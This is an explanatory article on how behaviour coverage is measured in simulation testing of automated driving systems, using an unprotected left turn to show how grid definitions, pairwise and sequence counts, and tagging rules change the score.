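# Behaviour coverage in autonomous vehicle testing: how it is measured and where it can mislead

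## What behaviour coverage is meant to measure

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits. Its developers cannot test it on real roads in every kind of traffic it will meet, because dangerous situations are rare and nobody may stage them with live pedestrians. They therefore do much of the testing in simulation. A program lays out a road, moves other road users along it, gives the ADS the readings it would get there, and moves a simulated car as the ADS commands. A new UN regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials (UN News, 2026).

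Behaviour coverage is the share of a defined set of driving behaviours, by the vehicle under test or by the road users around it, that a test suite has exercised. It is one way to assess what a large amount of simulated driving has tested. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that there is no single best way to define coverage. The same suite can score very differently under different definitions.

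### A left turn across traffic

Suppose a car has to turn left at a crossroads in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green, but so is the light for oncoming traffic, so the car must find a gap. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. One car is approaching from the opposite direction, and a pedestrian at the edge of the street the turning car is about to enter may step onto the crossing.

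People get this wrong often enough. Czarnecki (2026), in *Public Crash Video Evidence for Adapting Euro NCAP Intersection Scenarios*, reviewed 100 videos of intersection crashes in the United States and Canada. In 28 of them a car turned left across the path of an oncoming car, and in one more a car turning left on green hit a pedestrian on the crossing. (These are clips that people chose to upload, so the counts are not crash rates.)

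The turning car in this example is the ego vehicle, the vehicle under test. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the ADS is designed to drive. The test suite need not include a left turn in snow if the ODD excludes snow, but a suite with only dry afternoons is incomplete if the ODD includes rain at night.

A scenario describes how a traffic scene develops over time. The standard vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), treats it as a sequence of snapshots, usually with the ego vehicle and its interactions in them. A scenario for the left turn might put the oncoming car 60 metres away at 50 km/h and have the pedestrian step off the kerb two seconds after the start. A situation fixes less. In the sense of Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated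 Autonomous Car*, it is a starting state plus rules for how things may develop, with no set order of events. The car and the pedestrian begin in the same places, but now the oncoming driver brakes if the ego vehicle enters the lane ahead, and the pedestrian walks once the near lane is clear. What happens then depends partly on the ego vehicle. (ISO uses "situation" differently, for the scene as the ego vehicle meets it.)

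A test run is one execution of a scenario or a situation, with a specific value for every speed, distance and delay. The pass criterion is the rule that decides whether the run was acceptable. A later part of the same series, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), includes this criterion in a test case, along with the inputs, the steps and the platform. The crudest criterion is "no collision"; a better one might start from traffic law. California's *Vehicle Code section 21801* requires a driver turning left to yield to every oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard, until the turn is reasonably safe. Once the driver has yielded and signalled, oncoming drivers must yield to the turning driver. Before a computer can apply this rule, somebody has to define "hazard" in metres or seconds.

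Behaviour coverage does not measure whether the vehicle passes the test. A run in which the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian covers the pedestrian's behaviour just as well as a run in which the vehicle stops. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) leaves out the car's result because it focuses on how the simulated pedestrians behave.

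### The ratio and its denominator

The arithmetic is short. Call each item to be covered a cell, whether it is a single behaviour or a combination of behaviour and conditions. Then:

coverage = cells that at least one test run exercised ÷ all cells in the defined set

The hard part is drawing up the "defined set". Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) give the clearest example in *Situation coverage*, a technical report that did much to bring the idea of coverage to autonomous robots. They simplify a road map so that roads run only north, south, east and west, which leaves 15 possible junction shapes, from a dead end to a full crossroads. They then add four types of road user: car, bicycle, heavy lorry and pedestrian. A tester has 15 + 4 = 19 cells to fill if the ego vehicle must meet every junction shape and every type of road user, but 15 × 4 = 60 if it must meet every type at every shape.

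Suppose a suite sends the ego vehicle through all 15 shapes with a car present, and at one of them also brings in a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian. The same test runs score 100 per cent under the 19-cell definition but only 30 per cent under the 60-cell definition, where they fill 18 cells.

To calculate their ratio, de Gelder and colleagues must also choose which categories of scenario to include, which attributes to look for in each category, and how many examples of each category-attribute pair to require. On a set of German motorway recordings, they reached 100 per cent when they required ten examples, and less when they required many more. DGITM (2025), part of the French transport ministry, acknowledged that a finite list of scenarios can work against the aim of covering a broad range of possibilities. It therefore kept the listed scenarios abstract, so that each covers many cases.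 This makes the list manageable but leaves more details unspecified within each scenario.

A cell that nobody defined does not lower the coverage score. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, includes a left turn across an oncoming car in its tests of automatic emergency braking. Czarnecki notes that Euro NCAP's test catalogue specifies this turn only with a clear view and always has the tested car making the turn. In 9 of the 28 crashes he examines, something blocked the view. In one, a school bus waiting to turn hid the two cars from each other. A suite that ran every test of this turn in the catalogue would score 100 per cent against it without testing a blocked view.

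### What other counts leave out

Test engineers had many other measures before anyone proposed counting situations. Alexander and colleagues review the usual ones and argue that none is enough alone.

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that the tests have run. It doesn't measure code that nobody wrote. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads, tests can exercise all three branches without revealing that it has no sensible way to handle snow. Hawkins and Alexander give the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If the control software has no logic for this, a tester will find no unexecuted line that points to the omission. In the left turn, the missing logic might concern a pedestrian who starts across and then turns back.

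Code coverage is even less informative for software that relies on machine learning. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests that developers had written for Autoware, an open-source driving platform. Eight of its ten modules had runnable tests. The exceptions were perception and sensing, whose performance, according to the study, depends more on trained models and sensors than on the logic of the code. A neural network typically executes much the same lines whether it detects a pedestrian or misses one, so even complete code coverage of the perception module would show little about how well it detects pedestrians.

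An experiment on Apollo, another open ADS, shows how quickly code coverage can level off. In *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a small artificial map of eight junctions from the features of a San Francisco map. Driving it reached nearly the same code coverage as driving the full San Francisco map. They considered this a success for the small map, since real maps repeat similar junctions. The result also shows that code coverage can miss differences between driving situations. Apollo's code handled a right turn on green much like driving straight on, so a test suite could leave out one of the two and lose little code coverage, even though the pedestrians are in different places.

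Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that the tests have checked. It fails in a similar way, but the omission happens earlier, when the requirements are written. If nobody wrote a requirement about over-wide vehicles, coverage can be complete without a test for them. These tests check the system against its specification, so they can miss faults in the specification itself. Testers and programmers may also share a wrong assumption, in which case the tests will miss the faults it causes. Alexander and colleagues hope that listing the parts of a situation (terrain, weather, other road users) and combining them is indirect enough that the analysts' mistakes will match the programmers' less often. They do not expect the analysts to make fewer mistakes overall.

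By scenario coverage, they mean testing against a representative set of scripted stories, and they object that the set is likely to be small and each story narrow. Suppose the script has the pedestrian step out after two seconds, whatever the car does. If the ego vehicle waits five seconds before turning, the street is already empty, and the test doesn't show how the vehicle responds to a pedestrian. Much of the behaviour that matters begins only once the vehicle has left the expected course and other road users have to respond to it.

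The remaining measures are raw totals: the number of scenarios and the number of simulated miles. De Gelder and colleagues observe that neither has an upper limit, so neither can give a percentage. Nor do the totals show how much of the testing is repetition. Hawkins and Alexander had a program generate 20,000 random road maps and sorted them by three distances, each divided into six bands, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The maps filled about 80 per cent of the cells, or about 173, so more than 99 in every 100 maps landed in a cell that an earlier map had already filled. Those maps were not necessarily redundant, since two maps in the same cell can still differ in something that affects the ADS. Counting them as the same assumes that the ADS would pass or fail alike on both, which testers call the uniformity hypothesis.

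### On the map, or in the run

A tester can judge coverage before or after a test, and the York report emphasises the difference. Before the run, the tester ticks the cell for "lorry at a T-junction" if the map contains both. After the run, the tester ticks it only if the ego vehicle entered that junction and dealt with a lorry there. Alexander and colleagues suggest defining "dealt with" strictly, to mean that the ego vehicle had to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule with respect to the lorry.

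The left turn shows why they prefer to count what happens in the run. Every map in a suite may include the pedestrian, but in every run the pedestrian may have reached the far kerb before the ego vehicle arrives. A pass in such a run is also worth very little. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe an ego vehicle that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it go through without changing what it is doing. It passes the test, but nobody can tell whether it drove well or would have driven through regardless. Their remedy is to build tests in which the ego vehicle must visibly change what it is doing.

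Counting interactions during the run takes more work. Someone has to write a detector for them, which the York authors admit could be difficult, and find starting conditions that lead to the wanted encounter. Even then, a suite could fill all 60 cells of their grid and still miss a fault. They imagine an ADS that ignores the length of other vehicles and so turns at the same time as a lorry whose rear wheels swing wide. The fault appears only if both vehicles enter from particular arms of the junction at the right moment, and the grid records neither the arms nor the timing.

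### Three things called behaviour

The word "behaviour" causes trouble of its own, because researchers use it for three different things.

Behaviour can mean what the ego vehicle does, such as waiting, creeping forward, turning or stopping. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, are concerned with behaviour in this sense when they object that existing coverage criteria do not guarantee that tests exercise the different decisions an autonomous driving system (ADS) can take. Behaviour can also mean what other road users do. The criterion of Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, concerns the vehicles around the ADS. A third meaning is the interaction between the ego vehicle and other road users. Under the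 strict definition of Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, an interaction occurs only when at least two road users behave as if influenced by the possibility that both are heading for the same space at the same time.

A small invented example shows how much these can differ. The ego vehicle has four possible manoeuvres: turn without stopping, wait at the line and then turn, creep into the junction and wait there, or stop part-way through the turn. The oncoming car can hold its speed, slow down or speed up, and the pedestrian can stay put, cross, or start crossing and turn back, which makes nine combinations for the surroundings.

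One suite runs all nine, but always starts the oncoming car close by. The ego vehicle therefore waits at the line every time, and by the time it turns, the pedestrian has finished and the road is clear. This suite covers nine out of nine for the other road users but only one out of four for the ego vehicle. Another suite has only four runs, in which the oncoming car always holds its speed, the pedestrian always crosses, and only the timing changes. Those changes produce all four manoeuvres, including a stop part-way through the turn for the pedestrian after the oncoming car has passed. Coverage is then four out of four for the ego vehicle and one out of nine for the other road users.

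With the suites combined, both scores are 100 per cent. Yet no run includes the dangerous case, in which the ego vehicle pulls across in front of the oncoming car, meets the pedestrian, and stops in the lane as the car approaches. Combining the two lists gives a stricter measure with 4 × 9 = 36 cells, of which the 13 runs fill 12. This measure doesn't reveal the gap either, because the dangerous case belongs to the cell "stops part-way, car holds speed, pedestrian crosses", which a harmless run has already filled. To count the interaction, the cell's definition must include the condition that the car was still approaching.

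### Why count at all

Alexander and colleagues argue that anyone who declares the testing of an ADS adequate is claiming that it has encountered an adequate range of situations, even if they rely on experienced testers and publish no coverage percentage. Without a metric, outsiders have nothing to check.

A written grid of situations shows which ones no run has covered. If no run has put a lorry at a T-junction, that cell is empty, and somebody must either run the test or explain why it falls outside the operational design domain (ODD). Drawing up the grid also tends to remind people of cases they had forgotten. Coverage also gives a program that searches for new tests a score to improve. Without one, the program can do little better than generate tests at random.

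The same authors warn that a generator that aims only at filling cells may produce a patchwork of tests that each touch one cell and are never hard for the vehicle. They think the measure may be most useful as a check on a suite that testers have built by other means, and they would never use it alone. They say it is quite unclear how much confidence a score below 100 per cent should give. They also want a reason, from past accidents or from a model of how such systems work, to believe that a grid divides the world in the right places. In 2015 they had no experimental results, but they expected testing guided by situation coverage to be a cost-effective way to find faults. They proposed to check this by planting defects in a system and counting how many the tests caught.

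## Counting coverage against a list of behaviours

Alexander and colleagues proposed a grid that crossed junction shapes with types of road user. To count behaviour instead, an engineer first chooses a list of driving behaviours, then crosses it with attributes of the ODD, such as road type and lighting, and strikes out the combinations that cannot happen. The engineer tags each test run with the cells it exercised. Coverage is the number of tagged cells divided by the number of cells left in the grid.

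### The lists in use

*Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (BSI Flex 1891, 2025), from the British Standards Institution, offers developers, test houses and approval agencies a common vocabulary. It describes what the ADS and other road users do under three headings (signalling, positioning and manoeuvre), each divided into subclasses. In the left turn, the ego vehicle's indicator would count as signalling, its place in the lane at the stop line as positioning, and the turn itself as a manoeuvre. An oncoming driver flashing the headlights would also count as signalling.

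BSI adds a fourth heading, situation awareness, for the competencies of the ADS. It is harder to tag than the other three because an observer can see whether the car signalled, but can only infer whether it had detected a pedestrian.

BSI deliberately does not provide a coverage measure in Flex 1891. The document's scope excludes both the choice of behaviours for a scenario and the procedures for testing how an ADS responds to them. A developer can use its terms but still has to decide which of them become cells.

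The older American *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (SAE International, 2021) starts from the driving task. It comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Developers following it break the driving task into general behaviours, check that these map onto an elemental set of competencies, and derive a way to measure each one. The automated driving system (ADS) may need several competencies at once. A left turn, for example, also involves obeying the signal and yielding. The consortium claims only that competence across the set gives a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment.

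*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 behaviours, based on the AVSC practice. Its authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. Eight of the behaviours are for motorways, eight for towns, and five for hubs, the depots where vehicles queue and dock. The paper also distinguishes between manoeuvres, behaviours and competencies, terms that people often use interchangeably. Braking is a manoeuvre. Changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour, because it has a goal. A competency adds conditions and a standard of performance, for example changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap, measured against stated limits.

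A run exercises a behaviour as soon as the ego vehicle attempts it, but a competency in the AVSC sense is a demonstrated capability, so only runs that the vehicle passes should count towards it. A tester who fills a grid of competencies with runs regardless of their outcome has measured behaviour coverage, and calling it competency coverage overstates what the vehicle has been shown to do.

For each behaviour, Shinde and colleagues specify what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the ADS must detect, how to measure it and which conditions make it harder. Their unprotected left turn begins when the signal permits it, the ADS has accepted a gap in the oncoming traffic and no pedestrian is on the conflicting crossing. It ends when the car is centred in its new lane and clear of the junction. These criteria work better for specifying the turn than for tagging examples of it. If the car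 turns towards a pedestrian already on the crossing, it has not met the conditions for beginning the turn, so a program that applied the criteria literally would not count one of the worst possible failures as an unprotected left turn.

The authors call the list illustrative, one of many ways to group behaviours. As a checklist, it has some odd gaps. Emergency braking and responding to an emergency vehicle appear only under motorways. A robotaxi developer who adopted just the eight urban behaviours could reach 100 per cent coverage without ever testing how its vehicles respond to an ambulance.

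### Crossing the list with conditions

Attributes of the ODD have taxonomies of their own. Khastgir (2020), in *PAS 1883:2020*, drew up a British one, which covers matters such as the geometry of the drivable area. Shinde and colleagues use a German model with six layers: road layout, signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. They write the crossing as

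S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

Here b is one behaviour, Ω₁ to Ω₆ are the possible settings of the six layers, and ω is a combination of one setting from each layer. The symbol ⊗ means "carried out under", and S is the resulting family of scenarios.

In their worked example, b is a lane change on a road with three lanes, each 3.6 metres wide. It is a rainy night and the surface is slippery. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane, leaving 1.5 seconds before a collision at current speeds. The pass criterion changes with the conditions. For rain and darkness, they raise the minimum gap by an illustrative 20 per cent.

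Even with only four settings per layer, the six layers would give 4⁶ = 4,096 sets of conditions, and 21 behaviours would bring the grid to 86,016 cells. Many of these combinations make no sense, such as docking at a loading bay in the middle of a motorway. Shinde and colleagues give only the formula. They knew of no public metric for how much of a behavioural specification a set of scenarios covers, and they leave such a score to future work.

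Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, had already shown how to remove many of the impossible cells. They arrange features in a tree, so that a feature is available only where its parent applies. For example, combining three road types (junction, single-lane road and multi-lane road) with whether the car changes lane gives 3 × 2 = 6 cells in a flat grid. A tree splits only the multi-lane road by lane change, which leaves 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

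The tester calculates the size of a larger tree from the sizes of its branches. If exactly one branch must apply, the tester adds the sizes. If all of them must apply, the tester multiplies the sizes. If any selection may apply, including none, the tester adds one to each size before multiplying, so four optional features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes. Schallau and colleagues treat the total as an upper bound, because a tree can permit combinations that never occur on real roads. They considered using a program to find the logically possible combinations, but logic alone cannot rule out unrealistic traffic.

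Somebody therefore has to judge whether each remaining empty cell is impossible or merely untested, because both look the same. Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics*, a post by a company that sells testing software, gives an example with 2,000 runs of an overtaking scenario. Of these, 500 had overtaking on the right and 90 had a speed between 70 and 80 km/h, but none had both. If side and speed were independent, about 22 runs should have had both. Something in the scenario generator, the road or the vehicle's own decisions probably prevented the combination. Deleting the cell would raise the score just as running the missing test would, so the engineer should record a reason for each deletion.

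Cells at the edge of the ODD are easy to delete by mistake. An engineer may delete every cell with snow because the ADS is not designed to drive in it. But snow can begin halfway through a journey, and the vehicle then has to hand over control or stop somewhere safe, so those behaviours need cells too. Shinde and colleagues find that existing benchmarks cover these behaviours poorly compared with ordinary driving.

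Traffic law is a useful cross-check on the grid. Zhang, Khastgir and colleagues (2024) generate scenarios from the ODD and behaviour in *ODD and Behavior Based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems*, while Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024) generate them from the rules of the road in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*. A tester can combine the two approaches by listing every rule that applies within the ODD and marking each one that applies in at least one test. If no test involves the duty to give way to a pedestrian already on the crossing, the suite has a gap, even if every cell for "left turn" is full.

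### Tagging runs by rule

Once the grid exists, each run must be tagged. Applied Intuition's *ODD Taxonomy*, from another supplier of testing tools, lists three ways to do this: by hand, with a program that applies fixed rules to simulation data, or with a machine-learning model that labels camera and lidar recordings. Rules have the advantage that anyone can read them and see why a run received its tag.

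Schallau and colleagues write their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at some, all or most moments of a recording. A vehicle counts as driving through a junction if its road is part of a junction in at least 80 per cent of the snapshots. It counts as changing lane if it is ever in a different lane from the one it started in. A pedestrian counts as having crossed if, at some moment, the pedestrian is in the vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead.

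The features that hold for a stretch of driving determine its class. The introductory example resembles the left turn described earlier. The ego vehicle waits at a T-junction while an oncoming car and a pedestrian cross its path. Three yes-or-no features (turning left or going straight on, oncoming traffic or none, pedestrian or none) give eight classes. One recording covers one of them, so coverage is 12.5 per cent.

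They then tried the method at scale in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They recorded 100 drives of five minutes each on three maps, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians at a time, and analysed each drive repeatedly, treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. They cut the recordings where one road section meets the next, which gave 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. A program classified all the segments in about two hours on a single processor core. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove every vehicle, so the results describe the simulated traffic and the method, not the quality of any ADS.

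The same recordings produced very different scores depending on which features were counted. Coverage was 100 per cent for road features, and the last of those classes appeared after about 12,000 segments. It was 97 per cent for weather, daylight and traffic density, with one class missing. Coverage was 72 per cent for interactions with other road users, 48 per cent for those interactions combined with road features, and 26 per cent when every feature was included.

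More driving would have raised the lower scores only slowly. In the set that combined road features with interactions, three quarters of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes that occurred. Overtaking appeared in 0.25 per cent of the segments on multi-lane roads. Five of the 16 possible combinations of interactions on those roads never occurred, and all five included overtaking.

The empty cells were more informative than the percentages. The full tree had 3,702 of them, too many to read, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. For example, heavy traffic never occurred at a yield sign. The three maps had only one junction with such a sign, on a small side road. Thousands more hours on the same maps would probably have done little to fill this gap, whereas one new map might fill it immediately.

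Another missing pair was overtaking and changing lane, which is strange because drivers usually change lane to overtake. The way the researchers divided the recordings may partly explain this. Lanes on these maps averaged only 37 metres, so a car that changed lane in one segment would often not pass the other car until the next.

A tag's accuracy depends on its rule. The 10-metre rule misses a pedestrian who leaves the lane when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 12 metres away, less than a second from the spot. It does count a pedestrian who stands still in the lane 9 metres ahead of a stationary car. Schallau and colleagues wrote test cases for every rule and watched videos of the simulated traffic, but they did not compare the tags with a set labelled by hand. They also had exact positions from the simulator. Sensor recordings from real roads contain errors, which can produce false tags and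 fill cells for behaviour that did not occur.

### Counting pairs and triples

When a full grid is too large, testers can count combinations of fewer attributes. They list every combination of values for each set of t attributes, and t-way coverage is the share of those combinations that appear in at least one test. They count single values when t = 1, pairs when t = 2, and triples when t = 3.

Take the left turn with three attributes: four manoeuvres by the ego vehicle, four behaviours of the oncoming car, and three lighting conditions. A suite of four tests might look like this:

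| Test | Ego vehicle | Oncoming car | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turns without stopping | slows down | daylight |
| 2 | waits at the line, then turns | holds its speed | dusk |
| 3 | creeps into the junction and waits | speeds up | night |
| 4 | stops part-way through the turn | stops | daylight |

All 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 single values appear, so one-way coverage is 100 per cent. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of manoeuvre and oncoming behaviour, 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of manoeuvre and lighting, and another 12 of oncoming behaviour and lighting, which makes 40. Each test contains three pairs and none repeats, so the four tests cover 12 of the 40 pairs, or 30 per cent. The full grid has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cells, and the tests fill four of them, or 8 per cent.

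Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because each of the four manoeuvres must be paired with each of the four oncoming behaviours. Sixteen are enough if the tester varies the lighting so that every manoeuvre and every oncoming behaviour occurs in all three conditions. That suite covers 100 per cent of the pairs and 33 per cent of the full grid.

The reduction is much larger with more attributes. Ten attributes with four values each have more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs, and a single test covers 45 of those pairs. Testers accept a lower t for this reason, betting that the faults they care about need only one or two particular conditions to show up.

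Pair coverage can miss a fault that requires three conditions together. Suppose the ADS misjudges an accelerating car only at night after creeping into the junction. The 16-test suite combines "creeps in" with "speeds up" exactly once, under one of the three lighting conditions. If that run takes place in daylight or at dusk, the suite misses the fault despite having complete pair coverage. A t-way score also does not account for the order of events within a run, which sequence coverage measures.

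The four tests are also difficult in practice, because the tester can set the lighting and script the oncoming car but cannot order the ego vehicle to creep or wait. The ADS makes that decision. Foretellix distinguishes input items, which the tester controls, from output items, which the tester can only influence. Getting all four manoeuvres may take many more than four runs. If the ADS never creeps into a junction, the cells for creeping will stay empty, and the engineer has to decide whether that is a gap in the tests or just how the ADS drives.

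### How the same tests get different scores

The score of the four-test suite moves whenever somebody redraws the grid. In each row below, the runs are identical.

| What counts as a cell | Cells | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single value | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Each pair of values | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Each full combination | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| Full combination, with dusk and night merged | 32 | 4 | 13% |
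| Full combination, with daylight split into high and low sun | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Full combination, with night outside the ODD | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| Full combination, with five runs required per cell | 48 | 0 | 0% |

Removing night from the ODD raises the score from 8 to 9 per cent, even though one of the four tests no longer counts. This change may be legitimate if the service will run only by day. Merging dusk and night instead raises the score more, to 13 per cent, but relies on the uniformity hypothesis holding for both. Splitting daylight lowers the score, but would be sensible for a car whose cameras have trouble with low sun.

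No single level of detail suits every system. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* advises developers to keep scenarios simple enough to cover but detailed enough to preserve what matters to hazard analysis. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that many different situations can occur within one scenario, so a tester can tick it off without checking how its conditions affect the parts of the system. They propose measuring coverage against the known relationships between components and ODD factors instead. For a car that relies on cameras to find pedestrians, these would include the effect of low sun on the cameras. This measure still omits any relationship the engineers don't know about.

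Software tools make it easy to change how coverage is counted. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a language for describing driving tests, published by the standards body ASAM. The *Coverage* chapter of its specification explains how engineers can choose which quantities to record, when to record them, and how to divide them into "buckets". A speed range from 10 to 130 km/h in steps of 10 gives 12 buckets. Engineers can also ignore some values, require a minimum number of hits before a bucket counts as full, or count combinations of several quantities.

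If the engineer sets no buckets, the software's defaults depend on how it stores the number. A whole number that fits in one byte gets 256 buckets, one for each possible value, while a larger type gets five. Tests at five different speeds could score 2 per cent or as much as 100 per cent, depending on how the software stores the speed. ASAM gives an example in which three observed values out of five score 60 per cent, but its specification does not define how to calculate grades, so two tools can follow it and still report different percentages for the same runs.

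Weighting also changes the result. Foretellix lets the user decide how much each bucket contributes to the total. *Operational design domain driven coverage for the safety argument* bases its calculation on distributions of the scenario parameters, so common conditions can be given more weight than rare ones. If the four cells in the example accounted for 60 per cent of all such left turns in real traffic, coverage weighted by frequency would be 60 per cent instead of 8. Weighting by how badly a turn could go wrong might put the figure well below 8. Either could be reasonable, depending on whether the figure is meant to show how much of real traffic or how much of the potential harm the tests cover.

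In practice, several people set the buckets and targets in turn. ASAM expects a scenario library's developers to set the original ones, since they know the scenarios best. A project team can then override these settings to suit its own ODD, without changing the library's code. In ASAM's example, the team narrows the steps for a speed difference from 5 km/h to 4 km/h and tells the software to ignore values from 10 to 13 km/h. The narrower steps make the measure stricter, while ignoring values makes it more lenient. Someone who knew only the library's original definition could not interpret the final score.

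BSI gave outsiders some say over the vocabulary by inviting public comments on Flex 1891 until 31 July 2025, to feed into a second version. But choosing the cells for a particular vehicle takes knowledge that outsiders often lack. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from a European research project, illustrates this with the colour of the car in front. A scenario has to include colour only if the ADS being tested responds differently to different colours. The developer is best placed to find out whether it does, but also benefits from a shorter list. An approval agency that writes its own list avoids that conflict of interest, but may leave out colour because it has no reason to suspect that it matters.

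## Calculating coverage from recorded movement

A tag such as "changed lane" or "pedestrian crossed" records that something happened in a run, but usually not when. The 36-cell grid for the left turn therefore put a harmless turn and a dangerous one in the same cell. In the harmless turn, the ego vehicle stops for the pedestrian after the oncoming car has passed, while in the dangerous one it stops in the car's path.

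A recording of the run contains the missing information. An engineer can use it to calculate the order of the manoeuvres, the free space around the vehicle, the positions of other road users, or the vehicle's changes of plan. Some of these calculations need no data from inside the ADS. By contrast, *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) points out that neuron coverage, which counts the units of a neural network that the tests activate, requires access to the network. All the measures below can be calculated only after a run has finished.

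### The order of manoeuvres

Suppose a car follows another vehicle, changes lane, brakes and turns. Under a count of combinations, this one run is complete because it includes all four manoeuvres, but it covers only one of their 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The order can change how hard the task is. A car that brakes before changing lane has to merge with faster traffic, while a car that brakes afterwards may surprise the driver it has just pulled in front of.

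Sequence coverage is the share of possible ordered series of manoeuvres that appear in at least one test. The idea comes from software testing. *Testing Event Sequences*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, defines a suite as complete when any t events occur in every possible order. NIST doesn't require the events to be adjacent because failure reports often describe a fault that appeared when one event followed another with other events in between. The run above scores as follows on that definition.

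| Series counted | Possible orders | In this run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two manoeuvres | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Three manoeuvres | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Four manoeuvres | 24 | 1 | 4% |

Two tests are enough to cover every ordered pair of events, because the second can repeat the events of the first in reverse. For ten events, NIST lists suites of 14 tests that cover every ordered triple and 72 that cover every ordered set of four, whereas testing every complete order would take 3,628,800 tests. These suites suit a technician who connects ten devices, each once, in whatever order the test plan gives. They suit driving less well, because a car may brake five times in a minute and the ADS decides when.

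Repetition also makes the non-adjacent count easy to satisfy. If a car drives four laps of a circuit on which it follows another vehicle, changes lane, brakes and turns, the recording contains all 24 possible orders of those manoeuvres, because the analyst may pick one manoeuvre from each lap. If only adjacent manoeuvres count, the same drive contains four orders, or 17 per cent. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) distinguishes adjacent from non-adjacent counts for a related measure, in which each step is a combination of values. For the left turn, one step could be "ego vehicle in the junction, oncoming car approaching" and the next "ego vehicle stopped, pedestrian crossing". Steps like these would separate the dangerous turn from the harmless one, which a sequence of the ego vehicle's manoeuvres alone might not do.

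The engineer has to divide a continuous recording into manoeuvres before counting them. According to *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024), describing a scenario this way requires a set of manoeuvres and the conditions that trigger them. Both affect the score. If braking is defined as starting at a deceleration of 1 m/s², a recording of a car in slow traffic becomes a long series that alternates between following and braking, but at 3 m/s² the same recording may contain only following. Manoeuvres also overlap. When a car brakes during a lane change, the order of the two manoeuvres depends on whether the engineer sorts them by start or finish time.

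Jin and Rajan (2026) argue in *Maneuver Sequence Coverage of Scenarios for Autonomous Driving System* that failures often emerge from specific sequences of manoeuvres. They compared measures on a large set of scenarios and report that 4-way sequential coverage detected 100 per cent of violations and threats. The 4-way combinatorial measure, which ignores order, detected 35 per cent, and ComOpT, an earlier tool built around combinations of scenario conditions, detected about 30 per cent.

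The gap is large, but a stricter measure could detect more violations simply because it requires more tests. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 scenarios lead to a violation. If 350 scenarios are enough to fill the cells of one measure, while another needs all 1,000, then scenarios picked at random would expose about 7 violations under the first (35 per cent) and all 20 under the second. This reproduces the reported pattern even though order has no special value in the example. A measure that gave every scenario its own cell would detect every violation but would be useless for choosing tests. Detection rates alone therefore cannot show whether the gap comes from accounting for order or from running more tests. A fair comparison would give each measure the same number of runs and include a random selection of that size.

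Some evidence suggests that recorded behaviour can help testers choose tests as well as increase their number. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a method that drops redundant road tests and runs the more demanding ones first, which cut testing effort by more than half without missing failures. The study concerned repeat testing of driver assistance, where testers already have recordings from earlier runs, and it ranked roads by how hard they were to drive. It supports using recorded behaviour more than it supports counting sequences.

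### The space a car could reach

An engineer can calculate coverage without naming manoeuvres. In *PhysCov*, Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023) use the vehicle's speed and direction to work out the area it could physically reach, then use the sensor readings to remove whatever lies behind an obstacle. They take a simplified outline of what remains as the cell, so a new outline raises coverage. They assume that two tests with the same outlines put the vehicle in a similar state and a similar environment, and so probably exercised the same behaviours.

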